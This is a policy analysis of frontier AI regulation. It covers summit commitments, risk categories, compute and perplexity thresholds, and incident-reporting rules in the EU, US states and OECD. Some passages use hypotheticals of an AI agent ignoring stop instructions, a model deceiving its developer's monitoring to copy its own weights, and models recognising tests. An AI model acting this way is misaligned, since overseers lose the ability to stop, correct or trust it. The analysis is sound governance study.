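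Governments went further at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In a ministerial statement, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be "severe" without suitable safeguards. As examples, they said a model might meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight. China attended the summit but did not sign the statement.

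Sixteen AI developers made their own promises at the same summit, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, judged as if a model had no safeguards, would become "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

Both groups had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the governments missed the deadline. The Paris declaration contained no risk thresholds, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it. In July 2026, according to Tse and colleagues, a scientific panel appointed by the United Nations was still arguing that shared, standardised thresholds were urgently needed.

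The companies did more, and many have published safety frameworks that set out which capabilities would lead to tighter security or a pause. But each company wrote its own thresholds, and some are hard for a model to reach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's, under which a model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the company's threat scenarios. If two rival models could each help a terrorist make the same weapon, Meta could argue that neither uniquely enabled the attack.

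The sixteen companies included a Chinese developer, Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), which agreed to define "intolerable" risk even though its government had not signed the ministers' statement on "severe" risk. Zhipu later wrote the framework for downloadable models with Concordia, but Tse and colleagues acknowledge that even then nobody had set thresholds specifically for such models.

Governments have kept the promise of shared evidence they made at Bletchley better than the promise of shared thresholds they made at Seoul. The countries at Bletchley commissioned a series of scientific reports, the latest of which is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). It examines evidence on all four of SFG's risks. Experts nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD advised on it. China nominated one of them, but the United States did not take part. Inside Privacy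 notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, so the choice of thresholds is left to governments. The report also uses "systemic risks" in a different sense, to mean effects on jobs and human autonomy.

### The four risks compared

The table shows which risks each text names. "Yes" means only that the text treats the risk as a serious danger, and the wording may differ considerably between texts.

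| | Legal status | Chemical or biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Mass manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Political statement | Yes, as "biotechnology" | Yes | Yes | Yes, as disinformation |
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | Political statement | Yes | Not an example of severe risk | Yes, as evading oversight | Not an example of severe risk |
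| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Scientific advice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Binding act, voluntary code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Binding | Yes | Yes, if unsupervised | Yes, as evading control | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Binding | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| TC260 Framework 2.0 | Official guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with other content risks |
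| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia framework | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Agreement is strongest on chemical and biological weapons, probably because it is much older than modern AI. Governments with different politics can still want to keep nerve agents away from terrorists. The United States, China and the EU's members are all parties to the treaties that ban these weapons, so their AI rules only have to address a new way of reaching an outcome they already prohibit.

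Governments agree about the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks only up to a point, because they carry out cyber operations themselves. They can agree that criminals should not use AI to shut down hospitals without agreeing on what their own agencies may do. California's definition excludes risk from the federal government's lawful activity, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

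Because of these exclusions, no law in the grid would regulate nuclear command systems, one of SFG's concerns. The United States and China addressed that danger outside these laws in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is better evidence of convergence than most of the AI laws, although it is a political understanding that neither country can enforce.

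**Loss of control.** Most of the texts include this risk, but they describe different events. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) found that people use the term for anything from a model rapidly copying itself out of a laboratory to a gradual decline in human influence. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, reviewed existing definitions and proposed three levels: "deviation", "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control.

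Suppose an AI agent ignores an instruction to stop and keeps running for an hour, harming nobody, until an engineer cuts the power. California lists evading a user's control as one pathway to catastrophic risk, so the agent fits that part of the definition, though that alone does not make the risk catastrophic. The EU's code covers whether people can still reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, according to a sample framework based on it by the evaluation group METR (2025). An hour's delay suggests that they can't always do so. TC260 warns about AI competing with humanity for control, and the incident would be a very mild case by that standard.

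The three texts do share a central concern, that people could be unable to stop a powerful system. Britain hopes to build on this through the "Manchester Compact" it has proposed for its 2027 G20 presidency. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs both the United States and China. The two countries could probably sign a statement on keeping humans in control, as they did at Bletchley, but it would be harder for them to agree on which failures count as losing control.

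The American frontier laws do not cover manipulation. Under the EU's code, companies must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, such as an AI system sending personal messages to two million voters and convincing many of them that their polling stations have closed. But this causes no deaths or property damage, and it is not on California's list of pathways. Other American laws may punish people who deceive voters, but a frontier developer has no duty to treat the danger as a catastrophic risk.

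Part of the reason may be that the First Amendment makes American legislators cautious about rules on persuasion. Deaths, injuries and property damage are also easier to measure than changes in people's beliefs.

Adding manipulation to the American list would not produce agreement with China. Suppose the same system urged two million people to join a peaceful protest against their government. Chinese regulators could treat the messages as a threat to social stability. In the EU, the call to protest would normally be protected speech, and regulators could object only to deceptive methods. The grid shows a "yes" for both China and the EU, but they could reach opposite conclusions about this campaign.

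SFG's list of two dangers is therefore more realistic than its list of four, but campaigners have not given up on the wider list. The *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026), issued during the UN General Assembly in September, names large-scale manipulation among the crises that governments must act to prevent.

### The same danger under different tests

Governments can agree completely about a danger and still disagree about whether a particular model poses it. Their agreement is strongest on chemical weapons, but suppose tests find that a new model could help a chemistry student make a poison and release it at a party, where it would kill or seriously injure 30 people. Governments could still disagree about whether that model poses a chemical weapons risk.

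In California, this would not be a catastrophic risk, because the law requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A company that had signed the EU's code would have to assess chemical risks regardless of the number of casualties. It would consider whether the model "significantly lowers the barriers" to making or using such a weapon, in the wording that METR's sample borrows, and then whether the remaining risk is within the level the company has chosen as acceptable. Under TC260's framework, a Chinese regulator could grade the risk by the model's purpose, intelligence and scale of use, but the grade would not by itself create a legal duty. An assessor using the Shanghai approach would also consider society's resilience, which might include whether hospitals had an antidote. Under Meta's threshold, the answer could depend on whether another tool offered the student the same help.

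These assessors all consider poisoning people at a party unacceptable, but they differ on how many victims there must be for a risk to count, what to compare the model with, and what has to happen next.

Agreement on the danger still has practical value. According to ICT4Peace, Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, told the launch meeting that the key would be to get enough influential parties "pulling in the same direction". Officials in Beijing and Washington don't need the same harm threshold to warn each other that a model is helping people make nerve agents. But to rely on each other's assessments, they would need much more than agreement on the danger. If a Californian developer concluded that its model posed no catastrophic chemical risk, the European Commission could not tell from that alone whether the model was harmless or could be expected to harm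 50 people.

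## Which AI models the definitions cover

Legislators cannot measure a model's danger directly, so they use stand-ins to decide which models a law covers: training compute, the developer's revenue or spending, the model's test results, or its number of users. Most rules start with training compute.

| Rule | Models it covers | What adds further duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's systemic risk rules | Above 10²⁵ operations by presumption, or any general-purpose model the Commission designates | Nothing |
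| California, New York and Illinois laws | Above 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue and AI spending, in two tiers |
| June 2026 executive order | Models the National Security Agency selects for their cyber capabilities | Nothing, since the scheme is voluntary |

South Korea's enforcement decree reportedly uses 10²⁶ operations too. The EU also has a lower tier, where basic documentation and copyright duties start at about 10²³ operations, according to CSIS. That figure comes from Commission guidelines, which use it as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

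### Coverage and extra duties

SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from every "frontier developer", meaning a company that trains, or starts to train, a model above the threshold, whatever its revenue. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. The revenue can come from any business, so a supermarket chain that trained such a model would probably be a large frontier developer from the start.

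Some summaries wrongly treat the revenue test as a condition of coverage. CSIS, for example, describes SB 53 as covering only models whose developers earn at least $500 million a year. Under that description, a start-up with $40 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have no duties, but it actually has the basic ones. The Future of Privacy Forum and *Beyond FLOPs*, by the Cravath lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, keep the compute and revenue tests separate. However, *Beyond FLOPs* gives an outdated description of New York's law, which includes a $100 million training-cost test and a clause on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) that are not in the final version.

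The Great American AI Act draft would have imposed frontier duties only on developers with gross revenue above $50 million. The FRONTIER Act drops the revenue condition for its lowest tier, so any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.

The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives adds two higher tiers, based on a developer's revenue and spending over the previous 36 months and recalculated every month. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, including spending on security and testing. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo an annual independent audit and register with the federal government. The thresholds for a very large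 frontier developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and it would have to retain a federally licensed auditor as well.

These tiers would cover different companies from California's. A laboratory that has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, earns $200 million a year and has spent $3 billion on AI over three years has only the basic duties in California, but it would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. A software company that earned $800 million a year and spent $600 million on AI over the same three years would have further duties in California, but it would not be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. The federal test is a better guide to who is building advanced models, because young laboratories can spend billions before they earn much.

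### Counting the operations

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute from a model's size and the amount of text it learns from:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the prediction takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

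With 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives these results:

| Parameters | Training compute | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above the US 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 9 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1.2 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

A model trained on that much text crosses the EU's threshold at about 111 billion parameters and the American one at about 1.1 trillion, so the 400-billion-parameter model crosses only the EU's.

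The parameter count a company announces can be misleading because many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only part of the model. If a model has 1.2 trillion parameters but uses 60 billion for each token, the formula should use 60 billion. The result is 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds.

The formula also leaves out later training, which both the FRONTIER Act and SB 53 count. The FRONTIER Act refers to "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not reduce its total by switching number formats.

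The EU counts more of a model's computation than California does. A recital of the AI Act includes the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model and another 4 × 10²⁴ to write practice problems for it. The EU total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold. California's wording refers to training runs and modifications, so the total there would probably be 8 × 10²⁴. A crosswalk that listed only the two thresholds would not show this difference.

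### What compute stands in for

Compute is used as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for danger, because a model with more training can usually do more things, some of which could help with an attack. The Commission gives a more cautious reason, quoted by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, which is that the capabilities of models above 10²⁵ operations are "not yet well enough understood".

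The American figure comes from President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold meant to be temporary. President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the state laws use the same figure. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn found that neither the EU nor the American regulators had explained why they chose their thresholds.

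Biden's order had a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a specialised model may be dangerous even when it is small. The Treasury Department's rule on American investment in Chinese AI still makes a similar distinction. It prohibits certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data is mainly biological. The state laws, however, cover only models with broad training data and general outputs. A model trained only on the genes of viruses would therefore be outside them at any amount of compute, even though help with a biological weapon is one of their risk pathways.

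Any compute threshold will include some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn accept this because a test with several qualitative parts would leave developers unsure whether the law covered them. But they worry that companies will stop training just below the threshold and release models with more errors and bias. This would be a serious problem if capability depended mainly on compute, but the evidence from 2026 suggests that a developer can stay below the American threshold without falling behind.

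### How quickly a fixed threshold erodes

Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn give the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. Under the formula, training a model of the same size on one-sixth of the tokens takes one-sixth of the compute.

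Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that pace holds, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability after *t* years is:

10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ

After 1.3 years, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 9.7 × 10²⁴, below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in late September 2025, so by early December 2026 the same capability would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵. The estimate is an average, and progress may be uneven across skills. But even if efficiency only tripled each year, a tenfold reduction would take 2.1 years.

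This appears to have already happened at the frontier, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ operations. Many used far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, even if it did not limit the pace of its own research. Compute would still matter a great deal, but much of it would be used for experiments.

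A commenter on backslashN's post pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold. If either is, Anthropic is a large frontier developer and has to publish a safety framework. But SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports only for frontier models, so those requirements would not cover Anthropic's Claude models below the threshold.

In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, according to CSIS. The EU's presumption would apply to all eighteen or so, but the American threshold would apply to only three, from two companies. These counts are estimates, and Anthropic says outsiders tend to overestimate the compute used to train its models. The American laws may cover few of the most capable models in use,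 even though their definitions use the word "frontier".

backslashN called the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A frontier model that needs less compute is easier to develop in secret.

### Lowering the number

The simplest response is to lower the threshold, for example to the 10²⁵ operations that Anthropic recommends. Its proposal would also limit the rules to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*.

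In October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a bill based on the same threshold. He said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The objection is partly valid for a compute threshold alone, because a run of 10²⁵ operations gets cheaper as chips improve. It is weaker if the bill keeps the size test in Anthropic's proposal, which would exempt a start-up with $20 million in revenue and $50 million in research spending, however large its model.

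However, a lower threshold doesn't stay effective for long. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, cutting the threshold by a factor of ten offsets only about 1.3 years of progress, and Congress could easily take longer than that to pass the bill.

### Designation

The Commission can designate a model below the EU's threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and types of input and output.

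The annex also includes reach, so a model's popularity matters as well as its ability. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. This test covers models whose flaws could spread to thousands of products, but it would miss a powerful model that a company keeps for itself. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest model was unreleased. It scored 186.3 on the company's capabilities index, compared with 179.4 for its best public model, according to 机器之心.

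A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider can therefore rebut the presumption of systemic risk, whereas a California developer above 10²⁶ operations has no such option.

Designation has its own drawbacks. The Commission has to find out about a model and gather evidence before it can act, and a developer can't be certain in advance that it has no duties. California considered a slower version. According to CSIS, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have had the attorney general report to the legislature if smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. Bringing those developers under the law would then have required new legislation. The final text doesn't include this provision.

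The June 2026 executive order relies most on an official's judgment. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision after consulting other officials, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

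This test does not depend on compute, so better algorithms don't make it less effective. But it measures only hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at designing toxins but poor at hacking would not qualify. Because the tests are classified, developers also can't determine for themselves whether their models qualify. That would be a serious defect in a law with penalties, but it matters less here because the order prohibits mandatory licensing or approval before release, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*. The government would like to see covered frontier models early, under a voluntary framework that was due by August 1, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

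### Reviewing the definitions

Lawmakers expected the thresholds in several laws to become outdated. California reviews its definitions annually, but the review can only produce recommendations, and the legislature would have to change the threshold. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. That seems likely for the threshold, since New York and Illinois use the same one.

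Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and could "increase" them by regulation, without going back to Congress, but could not lower them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best separates models that present catastrophic risk from those that do not, and to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. These requirements conflict with the limit on lowering thresholds, because greater efficiency means that dangerous models can be trained with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 36 in two years.

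The rule that the threshold can only be raised makes more sense if the purpose is to cover only the leading companies. As developers spend more on training, a fixed threshold can take in models that are no longer near the frontier, so a threshold meant to identify the frontier may need to rise. But the FRONTIER Act uses the same number to identify dangerous models, and a threshold for that purpose needs to fall.

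The EU gives the Commission more freedom. Article 51 of the AI Act lets it raise or lower the thresholds by delegated act, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Parliament or the Council can still object.

### Tests based on the company

The definitions could also set coverage by developer rather than by model. A company's total spending includes the experiments, synthetic data and failed attempts behind a successful model, which the operation count for one training run mostly leaves out. If Kaplan is right that compute increasingly goes into experiments, total spending should help identify frontier developers for longer than the size of a single run will.

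The FRONTIER Act measures this spending but would make limited use of it, because its tiers apply only to developers that have passed 10²⁶ operations. A company could spend $30 billion on AI over three years, train every model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and have no duties under the bill. Anthropic's proposal has the same structure with a lower compute threshold.

Michigan's bill comes closer to a true company test. It would apply to developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on computing for such models over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the bill's drafters had in mind DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost about $6 million to train. But as computing gets cheaper, equally capable models can also fall below a dollar threshold, and a company test can miss a small firm that builds a dangerous model by distilling a larger one.

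### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring what training achieves instead of how much computation it takes. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. After each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, its average loss over *n* tokens is:

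loss = −(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ

This loss is also called log-perplexity, and a lower number means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69, using natural logarithms.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He expects new transformative capabilities when OpenAI's figure reaches 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). The company's unreleased November model was at 0.732. Since February 2026 the figure has been falling by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster than before, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). At that rate,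 OpenAI would reach 0.70 early in 2027.

The proposal concerns voluntary limits on development, but a legislature could use the same measure to decide which models a law covers. Its main advantage over compute is that it reflects improvements in algorithms. A developer can also apply it before reinforcement learning begins, and unlike most benchmarks, it has no maximum score that models soon reach.

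Kaplan considers loss a valuable research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. The most important is that it misses what models learn during reinforcement learning. The figures he gives for OpenAI's models, reported by 机器之心, show how much this matters:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
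| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A law that covered models with a loss below 0.89 would include GPT-4.5 and leave out o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet have identical losses, even though their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse without making the finished product worse, for example by changing how training ends or using a different training objective. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. A developer that wanted a lower score on a general capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

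Finally, he objects that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller base models with more intensive reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger base models showed less misaligned behaviour in automated tests, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. The objection is weaker if loss is used only to decide which models are covered. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to assess and report risks but could keep training, so it would have less reason to change its methods.

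Companies' figures are also hard to compare because OpenAI measures loss on its own computer code, Anthropic uses different data, and the two divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. Their average losses per token would be 0.90 and 0.69. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so its models would appear closer to any fixed limit. A regulator could correct for this by dividing total loss by the number of characters, but it would still need a common set of test texts that no developer had trained on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises both problems but still considers the measure highly useful, at least for tracking one company's models over time.

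Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model, including a general capability index, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators would work inside the laboratories with access similar to that of employees. These measures would reflect danger more closely than any compute threshold does, but a law would have to specify the test conditions precisely. In Kaplan's own comparison, Anthropic's index scores for Claude come from its best internal settings and those for OpenAI's models from public ones, so the scores are not fully comparable. The measurements also come only after training, too late to trigger duties such as protecting the model from theft during development.

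## When an AI incident must be reported

A duty to report an incident usually begins after something has gone wrong, so it depends less on predicting what a model could do. The law must still specify which events count, how sure a company must be that one has happened, and how quickly it must tell the authorities. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, has proposed common terms for these events, and the EU and several American states have written binding ones.

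### The OECD's linked definitions

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
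- harm to property, communities or the environment

The other terms depend on how bad the harm is and whether it has happened yet:

| | Harm has happened | Harm could plausibly happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four harms | AI incident | AI hazard |
| A death, or a serious form of the other harms | Serious AI incident | Serious AI hazard |
| Disruption that may exceed a community's capacity to cope | AI disaster | Serious AI hazard |

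Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug. If a nurse notices in time, the event is a near miss, which the OECD counts as a hazard. If the patient takes the drug and feels sick for a day, it is an incident, and if the patient dies, it is a serious incident. The same error across a region could become a disaster if it overwhelmed the hospitals.

The OECD defines harm broadly enough to include psychological harm and damage to a person's reputation. If training a model on proprietary text infringed copyright, the training could be an incident before anyone uses the model.

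The OECD reviewed more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws before drafting the terms. *Name it to tame it* describes over 18 months of deliberation among experts and government delegates. Officials from the European Commission, NIST and the White House co-chaired the expert group with a researcher from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. The OECD's definition of a serious incident follows the one in the EU's draft AI Act, so the OECD and the EU did not arrive at similar definitions independently.

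The definitions set no minimum number of injuries or amount of damage. Each jurisdiction may decide what "serious" means and which incidents and hazards to address. This freedom probably made the terms easier to accept, but two countries could use the same term and still produce figures that can't be compared.

### A common reporting form

The OECD followed its definitions with a standard format for reports. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible items from four sources, including a public database of AI incidents and the OECD's portal on product recalls. They kept 29, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and the type of harm.

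The date, the country and the name of the AI system are optional, so two authorities could hold complete reports about the same accident without being able to tell that it was the same one.

The framework is meant for governments and national authorities, though anyone should be able to submit a report. According to the OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, it is non-binding and complements national rules rather than replacing them. The OECD also plans to use it in its AI Incidents Monitor, which has relied on news stories. The clearest sign of official interest comes from the European Commission, whose *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* says the EU is seeking to align its approach with both the monitor and the framework.

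California's form is much shorter. A report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Anyone converting a Californian report to the OECD format would have to work out the severity and type of harm from the reasons and description.

### Serious incidents and critical safety incidents

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

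Two groups of companies must report these incidents. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, which have two, ten or fifteen days to report, depending on the harm (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). This duty covers little until the high-risk rules start in December 2027. The Commission had not finished its guidance on Article 73 when the Future of Privacy Forum published *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* after the omnibus.

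Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets deadlines in days. The Commission published a reporting template for these providers on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

California's term is "critical safety incident". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

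- unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

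New York and Illinois use the same four categories.

The EU's definition is broader than California's overall, but not in every respect. If a chatbot tells a user the wrong dose of a medicine and the user dies, that could be a serious incident in the EU. It would not be a critical safety incident in California, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it and the death toll is far below the catastrophic threshold. If an AI agent ignores an instruction to stop a machine and the machine breaks a technician's finger, California would probably require a report, since "bodily injury" has no minimum severity, but the injury might not be "serious harm" in the EU. The EU's code also covers serious mental harm, which "bodily injury" would not normally include.

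Neither the EU nor the states has a general duty to report near misses. *AI Act Documents* reproduces the code's definition of a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Companies have to include patterns of near misses only in reports on actual serious incidents. California's deception category comes closest to a near-miss rule because it requires no injury.

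### Deadlines and when they start

| Rule | Event | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |
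| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York and Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

New York's reporting duty begins in January 2027 and Illinois's in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an encyclopedia article on the New York law, describes the state's 24-hour rule.

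The law firm Freshfields notes that California and the EU have similar time limits for reporting their broadest category of incidents. The starting point varies among US states. California's limit starts at discovery, while New York's can start as early as a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same "reasonable belief" test in Illinois.

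Suppose a patient dies on March 1, 2028, after an AI agent ignores an order to stop changing a hospital's ventilation settings. On March 3 the developer finds logs suggesting that its model caused the death, and on March 13 its engineers confirm this. The report would be due on March 6 in New York and Illinois and on March 13 under the EU's code, which also covers deaths that a model is reasonably likely to have caused. In California it could be due as late as March 28 if "discovering" an incident means confirming it. If the agent were still endangering patients in other hospitals, the 24-hour rules could apply.

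New York's shorter deadline was a late compromise. Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only confirmed incidents, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators accepted much of California's law but kept the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief test.

### Stolen weights and no injuries

Suppose that in March 2028 hackers copy the weights of a company's most capable model, which it trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The company discovers the theft the next day, and nobody has been harmed. The hackers can now run the model without its safeguards, and the company cannot recover the copy.

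| Rule | Must the company report it? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, within five days, if the company signed the code | "(Self-)exfiltration of model weights" |
| EU AI Act without the code | Uncertain | Whether the theft is "serious harm to property" |
| California and New York | No | "Results in death or bodily injury" |
| Illinois | Probably not | The state laws' requirement of actual harm |
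| June 2026 federal draft | Probably, within 15 days | No requirement of actual harm |
| OECD definitions | No duty, but the theft is a hazard | "Could plausibly lead to" an incident |

California's category for theft of model weights covers only thefts that result in death or bodily injury, and the New York State Senate used the same words. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says Illinois covers "certain" unauthorised access to weights, which suggests a similar condition.

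California's 24-hour rule would not require the developer to report the theft, even if an attack seemed close. The rule applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent danger, and the theft is not a critical safety incident until it injures someone. If the thieves later used the model to poison someone, the theft would become reportable, but the developer might never learn that its model was involved.

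The condition was added late to SB 53, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. New York's original definition of a "safety incident" did not include it. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, that definition covered the compromise of model weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. New York dropped this rule when it adopted California's wording.

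California might also require a report under its deception category if a model deceived its developer's monitoring system to copy its own weights to an outside server, even if no one was injured. The developer would have to conclude that the behaviour showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

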